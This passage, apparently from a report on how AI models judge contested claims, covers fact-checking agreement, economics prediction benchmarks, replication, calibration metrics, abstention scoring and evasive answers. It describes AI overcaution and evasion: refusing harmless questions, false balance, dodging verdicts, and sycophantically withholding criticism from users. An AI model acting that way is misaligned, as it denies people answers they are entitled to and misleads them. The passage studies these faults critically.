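The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, both significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the humans themselves. Versions of Grok accessed through the API did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the agreement among the fact-checkers.

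Fact-checkers disagree with each other, which limits how high a bot can score, so 54.5% shouldn't be read as a mark out of 100. Suppose two fact-checkers rate every post and agree on 64% of them. On each of the remaining posts, a bot can match at most one fact-checker. Its average agreement with the two therefore can't exceed 64% + 36%/2, or 82%.

A bot that was always right would probably score even lower. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and two fact-checkers are each right with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree 64% of the time, p² + (1 − p)² = 0.64 and *p* is about 0.76. The bot would then agree with each fact-checker only about 76% of the time. The true figure will be different, because real fact-checkers use more than two verdicts, read the same sources and tend to make the same mistakes.

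An answer key can also penalise a good answer when a claim has several senses. One fact-checker might rate "race has a biological basis" false because humans have no subspecies, and another might rate it half true because ancestry forms rough clusters. Both are reasonable readings of the evidence, but an assistant that gave a separate verdict for each sense would get no credit if the scoring program accepted only one label.

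The low agreement between bots may not be limited to Grok and Perplexity. Lenz found that leading models also disagree on verdicts, so the answer a person gets can depend on which model they ask.

One alternative to a single answer key is to have people with different views judge the answers, as X's Community Notes does. Users write notes on misleading posts, and X shows the notes that people from both political sides rate as helpful. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes a three-month trial in which an AI system wrote 1,614 notes and raters compared them with 1,332 notes by humans on the same posts. This method measures whether a note persuades people who usually disagree. Notes that do so are probably more accurate than average, though both sides can share a mistake.

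Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator reports that requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok arrived on X, compared with the earlier trend. The number of contributors fell as well.

### The direction of an economic effect

Fact-checkers mostly judge statements about particular events or figures. Social scientists more often ask whether one thing causes another, and the answer can differ from place to place. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such causal questions, using 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers, all published in leading economics and finance journals. The model reads a description of a cause, an outcome and the setting, such as the place and period. It then predicts whether the study found a positive, negative or mixed effect, or no statistically significant effect.

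In the latest version, from October 2026, the best of 19 models were correct about 84% of the time. But accuracy depended heavily on what the study had found. The models were correct on 78% of positive effects and 64% of negative ones, but on only 35% of mixed effects. When a study had found no significant effect, they were correct only 19% of the time and usually predicted that it had found one.

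This matters for an assistant because "there is no clear effect" is often the right verdict on a social-science claim. But scoring against the answer key makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A result that is not statistically significant may come from a study that was too small to detect a real effect, and a model that predicts that effect is then marked wrong even though the effect exists.

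In a second task, the researchers gave each model a finding from one study and asked about a similar effect in another setting. One pair covered the effect of subsidies on insurance take-up, first in a field experiment in China's Jiangxi province and then in an insurance exchange called CommCare. The models averaged 75% accuracy, only slightly better than the 70% a model would get by always copying the first study's answer.

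In 124 of the 415 pairs, the two studies had different results. The models got 56% of these right without seeing the first study but only 44% after seeing it, because they tended to assume its result would hold in the new setting. When the two results were the same, seeing the first study raised accuracy from 83% to 88%. An assistant with web search could easily make the same mistake. The New Jersey study of the minimum wage, for example, is relevant to a question about a much larger increase in a poorer region, but it may not give the right answer.

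Some models were much more accurate than others. Where the results differed, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time, compared with 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 48% for GPT-5.2. All three now have successors, so today's assistants probably do better than the 44% average.

The researchers also gave ten questions per task to each of three economists. The table shows the percentage each group got right on the same questions. "Closed" models are those whose developers keep the weights private, and "open" models are those anyone can download.

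| Task | Economists | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics effects | 35.6 | 55.8 | 47.9 |
| Finance effects | 70.0 | 91.7 | 85.5 |
| Effect in a new setting, with a related finding | 70.0 | 68.9 | 61.0 |
| The same, where the two results differ | 47.2 | 36.3 | 22.6 |
| The same, with a false version of the related finding | 23.3 | 50.3 | 39.0 |

With so few people and questions, a difference of a few points means nothing. The economists were often working outside their own specialities. Some of the models may have memorised the papers, although Lee and colleagues found no consistent link between recognising a paper and getting its result right. The low score in the last row may still reflect careful judgement, because nobody had told the economists that the finding was false, and a careful person would normally give weight to a published result.

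Still, the table shows that predicting the result of an economic study from a short description is hard for everyone, including experts.

### Published business hypotheses

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether each one was true. They asked the same question ten times, first in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and then in 2025 with GPT-5 mini. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%, but on hypotheses that the original studies had not supported, accuracy was only 13.6% in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025.

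Cicek and colleagues lower the 80% accuracy figure to 60% to correct for guessing, assuming a guesser would be right half the time. HealthDay (2026) reported this as a "D" for judging scientific or medical claims, though the hypotheses came from business research.

The adjustment is too generous. GPT-5 mini correctly judged 16.4% of the hypotheses that the studies did not support. If *s* is the share that they did support, the model's overall accuracy was at most 100*s* + 16.4(1 − *s*) percent. For that accuracy to be 80%, *s* must be at least about 0.76, so answering "true" every time would have scored at least 76%. The model did little better than that, mainly because it also answered "true" to nearly everything.

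Cicek and colleagues stress that GPT-5 mini gave at least one wrong answer on 27% of the hypotheses. It was wrong all ten times on 14% of the hypotheses, and its answers changed between runs on the other 13%. Instability, which the paper's title suggests was the main problem, therefore accounts for only about half of the 27%. Asking again would expose the unstable answers but not the errors the model makes every time.

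GPT-5 mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of a leading assistant now. The bias towards "true" could persist in newer models, however. The models in EconCausal, which included newer and more capable ones, were on average also bad at predicting that a study had found no effect. Journals prefer to publish positive results, so a model trained on the literature is likely to predict them. This helps when predicting what a paper will report but can mislead someone who wants to know whether an effect exists.

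### Experiments the model could not have read about

If a model gives the right answer about a published study, it may just be repeating the paper from its training data. Researchers can rule this out by asking about experiments whose results were published after the model was trained.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in Nature in 2026, tested GPT-4's predictions of 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would answer each version of a survey, then compared the simulated answers across versions to predict the effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation was still high for studies that were not public until after GPT-4's training ended. It was lower in a second set of 15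 very large studies, but still comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave the correlation as 0.85 in an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. A correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the results, but not whether they are the right size. It would be the same if every prediction were doubled, and GPT-4 did tend to overestimate the effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) disputes the method. Simulated answers can look like those of real people and still change differently in response to a treatment.

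*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. Vivalt gave models without web access the plans that researchers had registered before running their experiments. The models forecast the size of each effect, and Vivalt compared the forecasts with results that first appeared in 2026. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released from May onwards, after its knowledge cutoff.

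Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an outcome normally varies. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the effects were small and a forecast near zero would usually have been close. A fairer comparison is a simple rule that predicts the average effect in the other papers. That rule had a median error of 0.082. Astra's average squared error, which counts large misses more heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the rule and 0.040 for always predicting zero. The models therefore add information, and newer ones mostly did better, though the largest improvement was between GPT-5.1 and the rest.

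Repeating the same request also gave nearly the same forecasts; for Astra, the correlation between the two runs was 0.99. This suggests that instability is now a smaller problem than the 2025 study implied, but we can't attribute the difference to progress alone because the test differs in many ways from Cicek's true-or-false questions.

Vivalt didn't have human experts forecast the same effects, so the study doesn't show whether Astra would forecast more accurately than they do. The plans were also unusually detailed, and the models tended to do better with longer ones. Someone who asks an assistant whether job training works supplies far less information. The assistant would have to decide what kind of training the question is about, for whom, and compared with what, which is again the problem of separating the different senses of a claim.

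Forecasts may also be less reliable on subjects like race. The 2025 review *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* notes that models can predict the outcomes of economic field experiments but have blind spots on gender, ethnicity and social norms.

### Whether a finding will replicate

Published results are sometimes wrong, and researchers usually check them by repeating the study. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018. Of these, 151 (55%) replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and followed the original pattern. An assistant that repeats published findings as fact will also repeat their errors, so it would help if it could tell which findings are likely to replicate.

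The replications were part of a larger project called SCORE. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, two teams collected predictions from human experts and three others built automated systems. Jones (2026), who covered the project for Nature, reports that people were right 76 to 78% of the time at best, that the automated systems "failed miserably", and that newer AI systems are doing far better. Zimmer (2026) quotes Andrew Tyner, one of the project's researchers, calling AI predictions "still not that impressive". These accounts can both be true, because the newer systems could be far better than the earlier ones and still not predict very well.

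Results from small tests are easy to overrate. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tested four older models on 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. Mistral 7B had the best F1 score, 77%, and GPT-4o scored 67%. If F1 here measures how well a model identifies the studies that replicated, then predicting that every study will replicate would score 78% (precision 9/14, recall 1), slightly better than any of the models.

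The Center for Open Science has since run a public competition for automated predictions. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, its preprint on the first two rounds, calls such methods "promising but unproven". The third round covered 41 claims, all about health behaviour, compared with 132 and 130 in the earlier rounds. According to the competition's results page, the teams had seen the earlier results and may have expected about 10 percentage points more of the findings to replicate than did. A system can therefore look accurate in one field but overestimate how many findings will replicate in another where fewer do.

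Even a replication is an imperfect standard for checking verdicts. The SCORE researchers judged replication success in 13 ways, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the method. Tests such as EconCausal and *Unstable Intelligence* take their answers from the original papers, so an assistant that doubted one of those papers would lose a mark even if a later replication showed that the doubt was justified.

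## Stating confidence that matches the evidence

Accuracy figures describe an assistant's verdicts as a group, but a user who receives one verdict wants to know how far to rely on it. That depends partly on whether the assistant can tell which of its verdicts are more likely to be right, and whether it tells the user.

### Measuring calibration

A single verdict can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Even a well-calibrated assistant that says 80% should be wrong one time in five. Researchers therefore collect many verdicts on questions with known answers and sort them into bins by stated confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with larger bins counting for more:

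ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the number of verdicts, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that were right, and conf_b is their average stated confidence. Perfect calibration gives an ECE of zero.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, doesn't need bins:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

The confidence in verdict i is cᵢ, and oᵢ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

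Suppose an assistant gives ten verdicts with 90% confidence and seven are right. Each right verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. Saying "50%" every time would also have scored 0.25. If the assistant had stated 70% confidence in the same verdicts, it would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21, and its expected calibration error (ECE) would have fallen from 0.20 to zero.

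An assistant that gives 70% confidence to each of ten verdicts, seven of them right, has an ECE of zero, but its confidence gives no hint about which three are wrong. If it instead gave 100% confidence to five verdicts, all of them right, and 40% to the other five, of which two were right, its ECE would still be zero, but its Brier score would drop from 0.21 to 0.12. Both measures are therefore worth checking.

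### One figure for several senses

Contested claims cause a difficulty that weather forecasts don't. Suppose a reader who asks whether race has a biological basis might mean that humans have subspecies (with probability 0.5), that genes form rough continental clusters (0.3), or that genes contribute to a particular health gap that researchers have barely studied (0.2). Suppose also that these senses are true with probability 0.03, 0.95 and 0.5. All six numbers are invented. An assistant that blends them gets

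0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40

and 40% describes none of the three. It is far too high for subspecies and far too low for clusters.

A calibration test might not catch the mistake. If many people ask and the weights are right, the sense they have in mind will be true 40% of the time, so the blended figure of 40% is perfectly calibrated. But its expected Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than the score of about 0.08 for an assistant that states a separate confidence for each sense.

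Doubt about the facts is also different from disagreement among experts. An assistant could reasonably be 95% confident that genetic data can cluster people by continent of origin, and add that only 29% of the anthropologists in Wagner's survey agreed. Expert disagreement is still a reason for an outsider to be less confident, but how much less depends on whether the experts know the relevant evidence and are judging the same sense of the claim. Averaging their views can be misleading. In Clark's survey, some psychology professors were certain that genes contribute to racial gaps in test scores and others were certain that they don't, so an average near the middle would describe neither group.

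Even for a single sense of a claim, "50%" can mean that there is a lot of evidence and it is evenly balanced, or that there is hardly any. One good new study should change the assistant's estimate much more in the second case, and the assistant can say so in its answer.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The simplest method is to ask the assistant to state its confidence as a number. This works with any assistant, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer. In a 2023 study, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, much as people do.

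Researchers can also read the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of one). If the answer is just "true" or "false", the probability of that token can serve as a confidence figure. In a longer answer, the probability is spread over many wordings that mean the same thing, so a low figure may only reflect the number of possible wordings. People who use ordinary chat apps can't see these probabilities.

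Training affects the two methods differently. Learning to predict the next word rewards a model for realistic probabilities, but further training pushes it towards the answers graders prefer, however uncertain the matter is. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the ECE of the token probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 before further training to 0.074 after it. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in the same year that, for models trained further in this way, asking for confidence as a number often gave better calibration than the token probabilities did.

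A third method is to repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) improved on this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before measuring how much they vary. This detects made-up answers that change each time, but it would have given GPT-5 mini 100% confidence in its answers on the business hypotheses that it got wrong all ten times in Cicek's study. If training makes a model's answers more uniform without making them more accurate, this method will overstate the model's confidence more often.

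Finally, readers can gauge an assistant's confidence from hedges such as "probably" or "the evidence suggests", but training tends to remove these. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined the human ratings that developers use in training and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty, so a model trained on those ratings will learn to sound certain.

Training can also improve calibration. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier term to the reward, which penalized confident errors more than hesitant ones. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse. But the method requires known correct answers, which most contested claims lack. A model that becomes well calibrated on checkable questions may stay so on contested ones, but that would need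 to be tested separately.

### An audit from social science

Social scientists increasingly use language models to turn text into numbers, such as a score for how polite an email is. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) checked whether the models' confidence in their scores matched how reliable the scores were. They had eight models rate texts on 14 qualities, mostly on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a rating as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human one, such as 10 points. The models also estimated the probability that each rating would be that close.

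All eight models estimated their own reliability poorly, with Brier scores worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50% confidence. GPT-5 mini had a Brier score of 0.440 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.466, even though its ratings followed the human ratings more closely than any other model's.

On a smaller sample, repeating the question gave a higher ECE than asking for a numerical confidence in seven of the eight models. Token probabilities did best, with an ECE of about 0.18 to 0.23 in the four open models tested this way. The tasks were very different from Tian's, which may explain the apparent conflict with that result. On a 100-point scale, a model may divide its probability among 60, 65 and 70, so its confidence is low on a task where its accuracy is also low. When the researchers instead asked the same four models whether their own rating was true and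 used the probability of "True" as the confidence, the ECE ranged from 0.357 to 0.693.

Wang and colleagues then adjusted the confidence figures using standard statistical methods. Two of these methods often cut the ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but mainly by moving every figure close to the average accuracy, which has the same problem as saying 70% every time.

Trusting a model's confidence can also distort research. The team had GPT-5 nano rate sentences from Federal Reserve meetings as favouring looser or tighter monetary policy, and estimated how strongly these ratings were related to changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels and 0.0477 with the model's. When the team kept only the ratings in which the model had more than 90% confidence, the slope fell further, to 0.0261, although this filter should have helped.

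This audit covers labelling text rather than judging claims, and most of the models were small or cheap. A model also can't easily predict how strictly a particular group of raters used the scale. The audit is a good reason to distrust unchecked confidence figures, but it doesn't show how to read a leading assistant's "90%" about the minimum wage.

Testing whether stated confidence matches the evidence requires findings whose truth someone establishes later, and replications come close to providing that. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of them (62%) replicated. Researchers who had traded bets on the outcomes beforehand gave an average probability of 63%, which is excellent calibration for the group as a whole, though 21 studies is a small number. The automated systems in the third round of the Center for Open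 Science's competition may have been less well calibrated, since they seem to have been too optimistic. In neuroscience, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could tell real abstracts from versions with altered results, and found that the models were right more often when they were more confident. Those models are old now, and confidence that rises with accuracy can still be too high throughout.

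### When "I don't know" is the right answer

Sometimes an assistant has too little evidence to answer and should abstain. Whether it learns to do so depends on how people score it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses c points and abstaining scores zero, an assistant with probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points from answering. It should answer only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 50% when an error loses one point and 80% when it loses four. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests of language models use the first kind of scoring, and that this is one reason models give confident answers when they are unsure.

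The testing company Artificial Analysis penalises errors in its AA-Omniscience test, which covers business, law, health, the social sciences and other fields. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The current version has 3,000 questions. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores from before and after the change aren't comparable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

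Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partially or declined to answer. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

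Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For the two Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5, it also gives a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together, the two figures are enough to work out roughly what happened to every 100 questions:

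| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or abstention | Share right, leaving out the last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but about one in five of its full answers was wrong, compared with one in 25 for Argon. Someone brainstorming might prefer Claude. For fact-checking, where a false verdict may do more harm than a missing one, there is a good case for Argon, even though it fully answered only about half of the questions.

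Newer models aren't necessarily more willing to abstain. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported how often models gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they didn't answer correctly. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers among all models, so its 59% applies to the fairly small share of questions it didn't answer correctly.

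The test uses questions with definite answers and records only whether a model answers, not how sure it claims to be. On a contested claim, an assistant also has to distinguish "I don't know" from "nobody knows". If someone asks what share of Polish geneticists believe in human subspecies and the assistant finds no survey, it should abstain. If someone asks whether inherited differences cause the racial gap in test scores, "nobody has shown that they do" is a judgment about the evidence that the assistant should be able to defend. An assistant can also misuse "I don't know" to avoid a question that the evidence does answer.

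### How readers understand confidence

A well-calibrated estimate helps only if readers understand it as the assistant intends, and they often misread probabilities expressed in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but when David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked Americans to interpret sentences from its reports, most gave much lower figures. Putting the number next to the phrase helped in later studies.

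People can also misunderstand confidence stated as a number. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used AI at least weekly. Some took "85% confident" to mean that the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence as a sign that the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

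The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The researchers made half of the answers wrong, including one that recommended a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, the answer came with a label of high or low confidence, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, source icons alone, source icons with a sentence on how much the sources agreed, or none of these.

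People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale, giving an average of 3.77 to those marked as high confidence and 3.62 to those marked as low confidence. Their ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by about the same amount. Readers were therefore poor at spotting errors, and a low-confidence warning hardly changed their ratings. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but in the experiment, answers with percentages got the lowest initial trust.

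Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell more sharply after a confident error than after a correct answer marked as low confidence. They suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, but this doesn't follow if caution means understating confidence in every answer, because readers would then have less reason to believe the well-supported ones.

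The experiment probably understates the effect that good confidence labels could have. The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the labels carried no information. Each person also saw only one answer. Under these conditions, nobody could learn whether to trust a particular assistant's "30%".

None of the three topics was a contested claim, and a bare percentage would be even more ambiguous for one. A reader told that an assistant is "85% confident" that immigration doesn't lower wages could easily conclude that 85% of economists think so. The assistant can say what the figure refers to in a few more words: "I think there is about an 85% chance that this is right for average wages over ten years. Economists disagree more about workers who left school early."

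## Evasive answers

An assistant can have good evidence, weigh it correctly and still not give the person a verdict. Refusals are easy to recognise, but people can mistake other evasive answers for real ones.

### Five ways to avoid a verdict

Suppose someone asks, "Does race have a biological basis?" These invented replies all leave the person no wiser about it.

| Form | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about race. You may want to consult other sources." |
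| Complexity without content | "This is a complex and sensitive topic, and scholars in many fields have studied it." |
| False balance | "Some scientists believe that humans divide into biological races, while others see race as a social construct. Both sides make important points." |
| An easier question | "In 1735 Carl Linnaeus sorted humans into four varieties. Later naturalists proposed other schemes." |
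| Turning the question back | "That depends on what you mean by race. What's your own view?" |

A direct reply needs only a few sentences more:

"Humans don't divide into biological races in the sense of subspecies. Genes do cluster roughly by continent, and in some countries the race people report is a fair guide to their broad ancestry, though a poor one for people with mixed backgrounds. Inherited differences explain some gaps in disease but probably not most gaps in health, and nobody has shown that they explain gaps in behaviour or test scores. Racial categories are social, and how people are treated because of them can affect their health."

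The reply about Linnaeus is accurate, which makes this form of evasion hard to catch. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a similar example. A user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and the model describes the square as a historic site that has hosted large gatherings but doesn't mention the 1989 massacre. OpenAI marks both this answer and a plain refusal as violations.

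An assistant can start with "That depends on what you mean by race," but it shouldn't stop there. Asking what someone means is reasonable when the possible meanings call for very different answers. Even then, the assistant can usually answer for the most likely meanings before asking.

False balance has been a problem in journalism for much longer than in AI. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined American newspaper coverage of global warming from 1988 to 2002 and found that about half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how a panel of economists had voted on several issues. Those who also read one comment from each side saw less difference between the issues on which the panel agreed and those on which it was split, even though they had the vote counts in front of them.

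The falsely balanced reply about race is also literally true, since a few scientists believe in discrete biological races. But a reader wouldn't learn from it that 93% of the anthropologists in Wagner's survey rejected discrete boundaries between races. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and omit a real disagreement, such as the one among philosophers over the word "race", to avoid seeming falsely balanced.

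### Telling evasion from restraint

You often can't tell from its wording whether a reply is evasive. That depends on whether evidence settles any interpretation of the claim, whether the reply says so, and whether it leaves open only questions that depend on values.

When a user asks "Is rent control good?", an assistant shows proper restraint if it reports both of the effects found in San Francisco and lets the user weigh the interests of current tenants against those of future tenants. An assistant that answers only "People disagree about rent control" is being evasive, because it leaves out findings that would help the user decide.

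An assistant is being evasive if it says only "That is a sensitive subject," but not if it correctly and plainly says that no evidence settles the question.

In a harder case, one of OpenAI's own examples, a user asks, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" OpenAI accepts a reply that gives one argument on each side and then asks for the user's view. This is defensible, because the user asked what the model believes. The same reply would be evasive if the user had asked whether Black enrolment at California's most selective public universities fell after the state banned affirmative action. Enrolment records show that it fell sharply. Someone who asks the first question may well want the second answered too, so the best reply to either would probably include the enrolment figures.

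### How often assistants evade

Early chatbots often refused to answer political questions. Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh found that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when Google's search engine could find the information. In 2024 Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections and had it send people to Google Search. The same year, Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice political questionnaire and found that many declined to pick an option unless the prompt forced them to.

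In *How should AI talk about us?*, Zhu (2026) found that ChatGPT-3.5 was inconsistent about generalisations such as "immigrants work low-wage jobs". It hedged or refused some that Zhu considers well documented, including "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night". Zhu argues that this makes answers less accurate and can keep people from learning about real social patterns.

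That example shows how difficult the judgement is, though. American surveys find that women are more likely than men to be sexually assaulted, but that men are more often victims of violence by strangers overall. Neither figure accounts for how often men and women walk alone at night, so some hedging was appropriate, provided the answer also included the survey findings. Zhu's recommendation is similar and would let chatbots make such generalisations if they also clarify how far these apply.

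ChatGPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and newer models may have a different fault. Peters and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek took scientific generalisations to apply more widely than most scientists did. But those generalisations were conclusions of research papers, and a model could read them too broadly while still being overcautious about statements on women or immigrants.

By 2025, outright refusals had become less common in some leading models. In April, SpeechMap, an independent project that asks models to write about controversial political subjects, reported that Grok 3 complied with about 96% of its requests, compared with an average of 71% across models. In November, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of political prompts, in which its own Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, while Llama 4 refused 9% and Grok 4 almost none. The two tests made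 different requests, so comparing them doesn't show a trend, and newer models have since replaced all of these. Low refusal rates can also hide other kinds of evasion. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) points out that some models change the subject, omit information or repeat a government's line instead of openly refusing.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, August 2026) reported on replies that avoid taking a stance. The study used 200 Reddit posts in which people described a personal conflict and 400 in which people stated an opinion they expected to be unpopular. Each of seven models first commented on every post as someone else's writing, then received the same text as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies by stance, and its labels agreed substantially with human raters' labels on a sample.

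When the models addressed the user, they withheld many of the criticisms they had made before. On the personal conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 28% of its critical judgements and Llama 3.3 withheld 46%. On the opinions, GPT-5 took no stance on 18% of the posts it had previously disagreed with and 24% of those it had partly agreed with.

The effect often grew when the researchers told the models how the user had been feeling. When the user was angry, the rate at which GPT-4o switched from disagreement to no stance rose by 63 percentage points. That amounts to only about 24 opinions, because GPT-4o had initially disagreed with about 38 of the 400. Claude's stances on the opinions hardly changed.

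Li and colleagues then read a sample of the replies that took no stance, and found four recurring habits:

- *Answering only the least contested part.* One user complained about hypocrisy between political groups, and models replied that online discussions can become heated.
- *Restating the opinion* in other words and adding that the issue is complex, which Gemini did most.
- *Comforting the user* instead of discussing the opinion, which was most typical of DeepSeek.
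- *Asking an open-ended question* that moved the conversation elsewhere, as GPT-5 sometimes did.

These habits overlap with the forms of evasion in the race example, although offering comfort is a more natural response to a personal post than to a question about genetics. The researchers didn't report how common each habit was.

The study probably overstates how much models evade factual questions, which ask for a verdict. In the first round the researchers asked for a comment on the post, but in the second they sent the post alone, without asking for an opinion. A model that responds with sympathy to someone who hasn't asked to be judged isn't necessarily being evasive.

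Zyskind's test of unanswered research questions is closer to fact-checking. It showed that a model can have a verdict available and still leave it out of its ordinary answers. None of these studies measured how often current assistants leave out verdicts on contested claims about society.

### Why assistants evade

Training on people's preferences can reward inoffensive replies even when most graders would prefer a direct one. As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of graders give a direct verdict 9 out of 10, and the other 40%, who dislike the conclusion, give it 3. The direct verdict averages 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. If everyone gives a vague reply 7, training on average scores will favour the vague reply. Developers can avoid this problem by telling graders to mark down replies that don't answer the question.

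This does not necessarily conflict with Zhou's finding that raters dislike expressions of uncertainty, because a reply can sound confident without taking a position on anything controversial. For example, "This is a deeply important question with a rich history" contains no hedge.

Safety training, which teaches models to refuse dangerous or hateful requests, can also make them refuse harmless ones that look similar. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues tested this with safe questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Questions about race and intelligence resemble hateful requests much more closely than questions about Python do, so models were likely to refuse harmless questions on that subject too.

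Companies also have commercial and legal reasons for caution. A false statement about a politician can bring a lawsuit, and an offensive answer about race can become a news story, but a vague answer is unlikely to attract coverage. Governments add to the pressure. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and American politicians have accused AI companies of liberal bias. When OpenAI loosened its rules on controversial topics in early 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* noted that some of the company's accusers had recently gained the power to punish it. OpenAI denied any political motive, a claim that outsiders cannot easily check. Still, the episode shows that political pressure could make an assistant more willing to discuss controversial topics as well as less.

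Written rules can cause evasion when a model applies them too broadly. "Don't take sides on moral questions" is a sensible instruction, but a model may follow it whenever a question merely sounds political.

### What the rules say about contested questions

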